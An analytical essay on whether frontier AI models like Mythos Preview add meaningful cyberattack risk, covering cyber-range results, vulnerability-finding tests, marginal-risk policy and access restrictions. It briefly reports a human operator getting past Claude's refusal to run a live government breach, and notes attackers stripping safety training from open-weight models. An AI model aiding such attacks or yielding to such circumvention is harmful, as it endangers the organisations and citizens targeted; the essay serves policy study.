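Many people concluded in the spring, on reasonable evidence, that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It never completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 then also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

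On May 13, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited AISI's evaluation and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If the public already had an equivalent model and no catastrophe had followed, Anthropic's caution looked like publicity.

But AISI had first tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before Anthropic had finished work on the model. The version that went to Project Glasswing's members was stronger. A newer checkpoint that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which no other model had done. As Epoch AI explains, people who called the two models equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early version. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests people used to compare them, so even a large difference would hardly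 have shown.

The range results alone are not strong evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally good, Mythos Preview would lead by 6 to 3 or more by chance nearly one time in five. The completions of Cooling Tower add a little evidence of a real gap, but most of it comes from the exploit benchmarks. The ranges also can't support a headline about finding vulnerabilities in code, because they test something broader. AISI has no model or security tool to sell, although it depends on developers for early access.

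AISI's ranges were also limited as a guide to danger because both were small networks with poor defences. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Its much harder Zero Energy range, which OpenAI's Astra models solved in December, came too late to resolve this for Mythos Preview.

The mix-up matters for capability thresholds because a developer can test a model, find it just below the threshold, and then continue training it. The version released to users may be more capable than the one tested.

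### Finding flaws when someone has narrowed the search

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued that cheap models could already do much of what Mythos Preview did. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, explained the function's purpose, and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

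The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it completely and another came close, but the other six fell short, even though the prompt hinted at where the flaw was. One of those six, Qwen3 32B, had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but wrongly classified the OpenBSD code as sound. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because success on one security task is a poor predictor of success on another. In a separate test using short, harmless code that looks dangerous, some small models did better than much larger ones.

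A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested seven of the models on the repaired code, most of them three times, and published the results. Only one model called the code safe every time, and 13 of the 19 attempts produced a false alarm.

False alarms matter most when a model is searching a whole program. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions will produce 10 useful reports and 6,660 useless ones. Small models would probably raise fewer false alarms than this on ordinary code, because the test used repaired functions, which still look a lot like the broken ones, and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to find problems. But a model that detects every flaw in a test like this one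 may simply flag every function.

Fort replies that a good system around the model catches these errors. It picks out the code worth examining, checks each report and discards the bad ones, so a company can afford to run a cheap model everywhere. Anthropic's own method worked partly this way. Mythos Preview first ranked each file by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, separate copies of the model then searched one file each, and a final copy reviewed the reports. Fort's argument also supports AISLE's commercial interests, since the company sells such a system.

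*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested five models on the same two flaws without the hints. The models, which included Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, received the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none found either flaw correctly and completely. The closest answers were partly correct. GPT-5.4, for instance, identified the right FreeBSD function and part of how the flaw worked in two of its eight attempts.

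When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, they did much better. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini all recognized the nature of the FreeBSD flaw on every attempt. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation once and a partial one seven times, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", therefore slightly overstates its results. Semgrep also reported that running a conventional filter before the language model consistently worked better than giving the model whole files. It admitted that this conclusion was "not unwelcome", since it suits the company's product.

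Despite headlines that suggest more disagreement, both experiments indicate that many models can see what is wrong with a function once someone has found the right one, so most of the difficulty is in the search. Fort acknowledges that his tests show the most these models could do in a fully automatic scan, and that he gave them no tools and no chance to run the code. Neither experiment included Mythos Preview, so neither shows whether cheap models combined with a clever system can match it over a whole codebase.

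### What curl's maintainers saw

The scan of curl was closer to ordinary use. Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it over about 178,000 lines of curl's code and in May sent the maintainers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. They classed another as an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. The report also described about twenty non-security bugs, and Stenberg praised these for being well explained and mostly real.

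Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws at a higher level than those tools had. But he noted that the earlier tools had the easy bugs to find, and that the model might be much better on other codebases. Stenberg doesn't sell a rival scanner, but he sells support contracts for curl and has worked on it for almost thirty years, so he may be pleased that a famous model found little wrong with it.

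Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could have found. Later releases of curl show that a number of vulnerabilities still remained. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them discovered by AISLE. AISLE (2026) advertised its six as a follow-up to the Mythos Preview scan, and one was the oldest flaw ever reported in curl.

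In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. That flaw was only the third in curl since 2021 to be rated high severity. The announcement did not name the finder, but if the flaw already existed in May, the scan missed it.

This makes the curl result better evidence for Stenberg's view than it was in May, at least for one thorough scan of one program. It does not show that AISLE's system is better at searching, because AISLE had been studying curl since 2025 and chose how much effort to put in, while other people were sending the maintainers more than one report a day.

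Anthropic later started a free scanning service for open-source projects, and curl joined it in the autumn. The first report, in November, listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, and the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they count as a vulnerability. Even so, Anthropic's system was good at finding real mistakes but too often labelled them security problems.

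The curl results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account in April. Carlini and colleagues had professional contractors check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and in 89% of cases the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. The samples differed, since Anthropic picked its most serious findings for human review and curl is unusually well tested. But the contractors also worked for Anthropic, while curl's maintainers have to decide whether a flaw deserves a public warning and a fix.

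### More flaws on record, and more money spent

Experience elsewhere was more favourable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations that had used the model through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to keep rising because flaws often take time to appear in the public record.

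The companies' own accounts were enthusiastic too. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. All these companies had early access to a model their competitors might not have, and some sell protection against the attacks such models make possible.

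The count of flaws is hard to interpret because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month searching its code with an older model and found 10 flaws a month. In April it spends $30,000 with a new model and finds 30. The new model may be no better than the old one, or it may be much better if the easy flaws had already gone. Readers can't tell which from the public figures, which omit how much each organization spent and what an older model would have found for the same money.

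Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in sorting its findings: it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real, so its skill at exploitation could make its discoveries more useful. Cloudflare, another early user, reported few false alarms. The curl maintainers' experience is weaker evidence than Epoch AI suggests. They found that most of the reported bugs were real, but they rejected four of the five that the report called vulnerabilities.

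### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploit building. The benchmarks show Mythos Preview well ahead of every other model tested in the spring, and outsiders checked the most important of them. Fort, the leading sceptic, concedes much of the point. He asked his small models how they would get round a practical limit on the size of the FreeBSD exploit. Several suggested plausible approaches, but none produced Mythos Preview's solution, and he accepts that this kind of invention is where such a model "genuinely separates" from the rest. The length of the lead is much less certain, with an interval of 3 to 13 months.

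Mythos Preview was clearly very good at finding flaws, but so were the models before it, and nobody has shown a comparable jump in discovery for the same effort. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest substitute is a private test in which Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Carlini and colleagues report 595 crashes in the two mildest grades for Mythos Preview, at least twice as many as for Opus 4.6. In the most serious grade, complete control of the program, Mythos Preview had ten and Opus 4.6 had none. Outsiders can't repeat the test, but its results fit the other evidence that Mythos Preview found more flaws than Opus 4.6 and was far better at exploiting them.

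## Dangerous compared with what?

The signatories of the June 2026 letter argued that restricting Fable 5 was pointless because other models could do the same things. Their argument has four steps, each with its own supporters.

1. Only the risk that a model adds to what already exists can justify restricting it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this standard, marginal risk, for most dangers that AI worsens but did not create, such as cyberattacks.
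2. Other models already offer the ability. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the letter named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.
3. Attackers can use those other models. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders "must assume" their adversaries have frontier models or older ones "almost as powerful".
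4. Restricting the model therefore does little for safety. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and one of the signatories, said that it would do nothing to impede attackers.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes most of this argument on his own in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). The conclusion follows only if the other models are equally capable in every respect that matters to attackers, and attackers would lose little by switching to them.

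### Where the standard came from

Marginal risk became a standard in AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models. In 2023, some researchers wanted governments to restrict these models because users could strip out their safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. They found existing research insufficient to assess this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in a report to the president. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, but not restrict open-weight models yet.

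In that debate, people mostly used the standard to defend open models, but developers now also apply it to their own closed models. For example, one of OpenAI's requirements for tracking a dangerous capability is that the risk it creates is "net new". In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

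Developers do not agree on what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines in current use. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some step of an attack using web search, 30% can do it with last year's best model, and 35% with a new one. The developer could honestly report that the new model adds 30 percentage points compared with web search, or that it adds 5 compared with last year's model.

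The standard is sensible. If withholding a model leaves every attacker as capable as before, the restriction has drawbacks and no benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. That comparison obliges a company to keep up with the safest systems available, whereas an AI developer can use a comparison with existing models to justify matching a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

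### What counts as the same ability

Two models that can both write exploits may still differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In a hypothetical case, each attempt at an exploit costs $40. Model A succeeds once in 50 attempts, and the user has to work out which one. Model B succeeds once in two attempts and tests its own work. An exploit then costs about $2,000 with model A and $80 with model B. The skill required probably matters more than the price, because someone who can't recognize a working exploit can't use model A.

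In spring 2026, many models could recognize a flaw in code that someone had already selected for them, as AISLE's test of small models showed, but far fewer could turn a flaw into an exploit. So the claim that other models offered the same ability was well supported for reviewing code, the subject of the government's evidence about Fable 5. It had much less support for autonomous attacks, which Stamos himself said only the Mythos models could carry out. The letter therefore makes a better case for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5.

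Three of the four alternatives that iTnews lists are closed models with their own safeguards. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams monitor and block them. If Saxe is right, the availability of GPT-5.5 shows little about what attackers can do, and the comparison depends almost entirely on the fourth alternative, Kimi 2.7. Saxe could answer that those attackers would also avoid Fable 5, so restricting it would still achieve nothing.

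But some attackers do use frontier models. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack. He added that fairly unsophisticated criminals were making money from AI-written ransomware. Saxe also relies on threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to argue that attackers have so far made only modest gains from AI. Those companies can report misuse partly because they catch it on their own services.

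Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a second dangerous model would add nothing to the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two always hold, because an attacker may choose the best-known model, and running an open-weight model takes more computing power and technical work than typing into a website. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. These doubts matter most for criminals with little skill, since an intelligence service would have no trouble finding and running Kimi 2.7.

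### How far behind open-weight models are

Saxe writes that open-weight models are "only a few months behind" closed ones. According to iTnews, the June letter put Chinese open-weight models just months behind the best American ones. Stamos told Axios that the Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws. Neither Saxe's post nor these press accounts gives a measurement, so the estimate of "months" is an informed opinion.

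The gap between Mythos Preview and open-weight models depends on the task, so no single figure can describe it. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit building, so open-weight models running four months behind that trend would need about eleven months to match it. The gap could be close to zero for reviewing a short piece of code, which many models already do well. An estimate of "a few months" might therefore be right for models in general but far too low for exploit building, the ability that worries officials.

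An attacker may also get more out of an open-weight model than its test scores suggest. Saxe notes that attackers can remove its safety training and then train it further for offensive work, which they can't do freely with a closed model. If the model is six months behind as published, such training could narrow that gap.

The gap also depends partly on how widely developers release their closed models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warned that this passes on the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the student once its developer releases it openly. Releasing a closed model widely can therefore help create the open-weight equivalent that people later cite as a reason not to restrict the closed one. Saxe thinks that stopping the spread of capabilities "clearly won't work", which is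 probably true in the long run. But slowing it by some months could still give defenders time to make repairs, so a short lag weakens the case for restriction but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether a steady trend is reassuring

Meserole told Congress on June 4 that the latest models' cyber abilities were "on trend" and not a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. Meserole described a similar progression in finding flaws. An AI system found one in the database SQLite in 2024, Berkeley researchers found 15 zero-day vulnerabilities with leading models in spring 2025, and Google announced about 20 more that summer.

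This evidence is good on coding but fairly rough on security. The projects that found the flaws had different budgets and searched different software, so their totals can't establish a precise trend. The difference between 87% and 93% is more significant than it seems, because it cuts the share of unsolved problems nearly in half. Meserole's testimony is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because it focused on coding and finding flaws, not on building exploits. Meserole's organization represents the companies that make these models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although it has a policy against lobbying.

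Even a steady trend would not show that the latest model is safe, because predictable progress can still reach a dangerous level. Meserole said that "the threat is real" and that anyone surprised by the recent models should treat them as a "wake-up call". The trend also matters to the argument from availability, because it means that rivals will probably catch up on a fairly predictable schedule. That makes a permanent restriction on one model look futile and a temporary one easier to plan.

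### How small steps add up

Under a marginal-risk rule, danger can increase greatly even if every release meets the rule. Suppose the best available model scores 40 on a measure of dangerous ability, and developers may release a new model if it scores no more than 15 points above the best one available at the time. If three developers release models in turn, each scoring 15 points above the last, the highest score rises to 85.

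| Release | Best model before | New model | Points added | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer B | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Developer C | 60 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

Each developer stays within the limit, but capability has risen by 30 points, twice what the rule allows in one step. The rule limits the size of each jump but not the final level, so it would have blocked a single developer from releasing a model that went straight from 40 to 70, although attackers would have ended up with the same model.

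*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues that if developers compare new models with existing ones, each new model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which companies also include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

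*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the idea of marginal risk. It argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this arithmetic with an example of three developers, each with an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. It falls to 96% if one developer stops, so that developer adds only about 3 points. If the chance were 1% each, one developer's withdrawal would cut the total by a third, from about 3% to 2%. The commenter was right about the arithmetic, but the result makes marginal risk look worse as a guide, because one developer's share of a very high total can be tiny, and each developer could use that as a reason to continue.

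There are three main ways to fix the cumulative problem:

- **A fixed baseline date.** Developers compare every model with the tools of a particular year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures help for novices with known biological and chemical threats against the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the table, a limit of 15 points above the original 40 would have stopped developer B.
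- **An absolute ceiling.** A model crosses the threshold when it can do a described thing, whatever else is available. OpenAI judged Astra in this way when it rated the model Critical.
- **Joint limits.** Every frontier developer accepts the same ceiling, so a careful one doesn't lose ground by keeping to it. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation.

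A fixed baseline or a ceiling stops the gradual rise only among developers who follow it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a static standard could put a company at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards. A baseline tied to a fixed date also becomes less useful over time. By 2030, a model might give a novice far more help than the tools of 2021 but still be weaker than free alternatives, so withholding it would achieve almost nothing. Joint limits would solve both problems, but they are the hardest to get. Saxe doubts that the United States and China could cooperate closely enough, given their record on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

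A fixed date or a ceiling is better for deciding whether an ability is dangerous, because the answer doesn't change when a competitor releases something, while marginal risk is better for deciding whether withholding a particular model would help. It is a mistake for a company to use a small marginal risk as evidence that its model isn't dangerous. Anthropic's policy makes some effort to avoid this. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's regular risk reports should be candid about models that pose absolute risk, even if those models add little to what rivals have released.

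### Clauses that respond to a rival's release

Some developers cite marginal risk in their safety frameworks as a reason to change their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

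OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly. OpenAI's planned revision of the framework may change the clause.

Anthropic's position has moved further. In 2023, it would have loosened its restrictions for competitive reasons only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, its policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of these industry recommendations used to be promises Anthropic made on its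 own. Anthropic still commits to certain protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, whatever its competitors do. In an appendix, it also commits to following the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2.

Other frameworks make the comparison part of the threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". On a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts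 in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

The case for rival-release clauses is that safeguards cost money, slow legitimate users and may protect nobody if attackers can use an equally capable model without them. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. A written clause with conditions is also better than an unwritten habit of relaxing safeguards under pressure, because outsiders can check whether the company met the conditions.

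Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably confirm that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. In 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Developers may also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model can look less protected than it is. Competitive pressure biases the assessment too, since a company that wants to relax its safeguards has a reason to overestimate the rival model's capabilities and underestimate its protections.

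Some kinds of harm also increase with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same error rate and as many users doubles the number of people harmed. The argument for matching a rival therefore applies at most to deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one working model.

OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer protects against a race to the bottom, because two companies that both made this promise could not keep undercutting each other. But if a third company releases a capable model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard satisfies the promise. OpenAI's safeguards then depend on its own judgement of what would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

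These clauses mainly affect companies that are catching up, because a company can use one only after a rival has released a comparable model. The restraint of leading companies is therefore weak evidence about how the clauses would work. OpenAI, for example, added safeguards to Astra in September. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Neither decision shows what the second or third company to reach the same level would do.

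On balance, a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's model is defensible for misuse risks if an outside body confirms that the rival's model is comparable and has weaker safeguards. If the company makes both judgements itself, the clause is too easy to abuse, because the company benefits from relaxing its safeguards.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer cannot correct a mistake about an open-weight model after releasing it, and testing beforehand often misses things. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users keep finding ways to get more out of it.

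In a hypothetical example, a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability the tests missed. If it does, attackers will cause $100 million of damage a month. With a closed model, the developer notices and fixes the problem after a month, so the expected damage is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. If the model is open-weight, copies stay in use for three years, until better defences make them harmless. The expected damage is then 10% of $3.6 billion, or $360 million. To bring that down to $10 million, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a missed ability to less than 0.3%.

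This is the best argument for a lower threshold for open-weight models. It also supports stricter testing before release. OpenAI's framework already says that if the company plans to release a model's weights, evaluators should retrain the model as an attacker might.

The opposing argument is that a second open-weight model may change very little. If attackers can already download an equally capable one, they will have that capability for the next three years whatever the developer does. Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that attackers would benefit, but thinks it would be far more dangerous if most AI systems in democracies ran on models that the Chinese government indirectly controlled. This is a serious point about dependence on foreign suppliers, but it supports releasing models good enough to compete with Chinese ones, not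 necessarily models that can carry out attacks no open-weight model could manage before.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, basing scrutiny on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would need standardized tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them would need only light measures. This is practical, but for misuse the comparison should be with the best open-weight model already available, after further training of the kind an attacker could afford. If the best closed model can build exploits but its safeguards stop most attackers from using it that way, an equally capable open-weight model gives those attackers a capability they couldn't use before.

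A lower threshold therefore makes much more sense for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability than for the tenth. But comparing each open-weight release only with the previous one would bring back the cumulative problem, and nobody could reverse it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Open-weight releases also need a fixed ceiling, which a developer should set below the level it would accept for a closed model.

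## Whether restricting access helps defenders or attackers

Even when a model would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere, withholding it may be a mistake, because the people who repair software lose it too. A sensible rule is to restrict a model if the harm attackers would add with access is greater than the harm defenders would prevent with it plus the other benefits users would lose. As an inequality, restrict if

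A > D + B

where A is the harm attackers would add, D is the harm defenders would prevent, and B is the value of everything else people would do with the model, such as ordinary programming. All three are marginal, so A is close to zero if attackers already have an equivalent model.

Two experts can see a model build the same exploits and still disagree about the size of every term. In an invented example, one expects criminals to adopt the model quickly and hospitals to install fixes slowly, and thinks most customers could manage with an older model. She estimates A at $3 billion a year, D at $1 billion and B at $0.5 billion, so she would restrict the model. The other expects monitoring to catch most criminals and software companies to make good use of the model. He estimates A at $1 billion, D at $2 billion and B at $1 billion, so he would release it. These totals don't show who benefits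 and who is harmed. Software companies may get most of the benefit while hospital patients suffer most of the harm.

### Saxe's case for wide access

In July 2026, Saxe argued in effect that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, so developers should make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models and watch for abuse. He accepts that attackers can use the same models, but he thinks the outcome depends on who adopts them, how, and how fast.

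He first argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI models. This is true in total, but defenders can't easily pool these resources. Each organization relies mostly on its own staff, while an attacker can pick the weakest target. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence unit, say attackers also need only enough exploitable flaws to reach their targets, and that they reuse the same ones against many organizations (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

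One flaw is not always enough for an attacker, despite the old saying. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many of Mythos Preview's most serious exploits were chains of flaws, and that defenders can catch an attacker at each step. A company that separates the parts of its network and limits what each account can do may survive an attack that uses a flaw it never knew about.

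Saxe's best premise is that defenders control the software under attack and can test it before release. A vendor can run a model over new code before any attacker sees it. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Talos expects the surge in AI-found flaws to level off once models have worked through old code and vendors check new code routinely. It cites the format string flaw, a type that researchers recognized in 2000, as a precedent. Discoveries of these flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. The decline is encouraging, but five years is a long time for discoveries to keep rising.

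Vendors also have less control over their software once customers install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime. Some older systems get no patches because their developers have stopped supporting them, so a model can find flaws that nobody will fix.

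Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI. In Saxe's view, they have a strong motive to adopt it because they are already losing, while skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organization they like. If so, the best attackers gain little from a new model. But CSIS, drawing on the security company CrowdStrike, expects mid-level attackers to gain the most, because they know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the people to work at scale. Unlike Saxe, IAPS thinks attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders do, and face fewer barriers. This seems right for at least some defenders, since a hospital loses far more when an automated patch crashes its systems than an attacker usually loses when an automated attempt fails.

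The evidence for his expectation that attackers won't rely heavily on monitored services is mixed. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT, both closed and monitored. The operator went from being refused by Claude to running a live attack in 40 minutes. IAPS reports that the operator took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months. Still, the operator directed every stage, and a company can at least ban such an account. Monitoring therefore reduces A but doesn't eliminate it.

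Finally, Saxe points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without any collapse in security. This is fair evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence about models that build exploits. Deception has also become more effective during that time. According to CSIS, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones.

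Together, Saxe's premises hold up well for companies that write and test their own code, but poorly for organizations that run old software they didn't write. Wide access looks much better over several years than over the first few months.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders with the model repair ten a day, so they need 100 days to repair all of them. Attackers with the model need 20 days to turn the flaws into working exploits. A flaw-day of exposure is one flaw that attackers can exploit for one day.

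If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have repaired 200 flaws by the time the exploits are ready. They repair the other 800 over the next 80 days. An average of 400 flaws are open during that period, so the exposure is 400 × 80, or 32,000 flaw-days. If defenders get the model 60 days early, only 200 flaws remain when the exploits are ready, and defenders repair them in 20 days. An average of 100 flaws are open during that period, so the exposure is 100 × 20, or 2,000 flaw-days, a sixteenth as much.

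That assumes every defender gets the head start. Suppose the developer vets only the defenders responsible for half of the software. Each half has 500 flaws, and its defenders repair five a day.

| Who gets the model, and when | Vetted half | Other half | Total flaw-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| All defenders on day 0, attackers on day 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
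| Vetted defenders on day 0, everyone else on day 60 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 17,000 |
| The same, but attackers steal a copy on day 30 | 6,250 | 30,000 | 36,250 |

If a developer gives only half the defenders early access, the other half is no safer than if the developer had released the model to everyone at once. If attackers steal a copy on day 30, total exposure is worse than with an immediate release, because half the defenders are still waiting for access when the exploits are ready. Restricting access therefore helps defenders more when the developer admits more of them, provided that admitting them doesn't cause the leak.

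The repair rate matters at least as much as the head start. If the model finds 2,000 flaws but defenders still repair only ten a day, an immediate release leads to 162,000 flaw-days, about five times as many as before. Actual repairs to open-source software have been slow. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Most of the reports were still recent, and the industry convention allows 90 days before disclosure, so the count of 75 understates how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a publicly available model.

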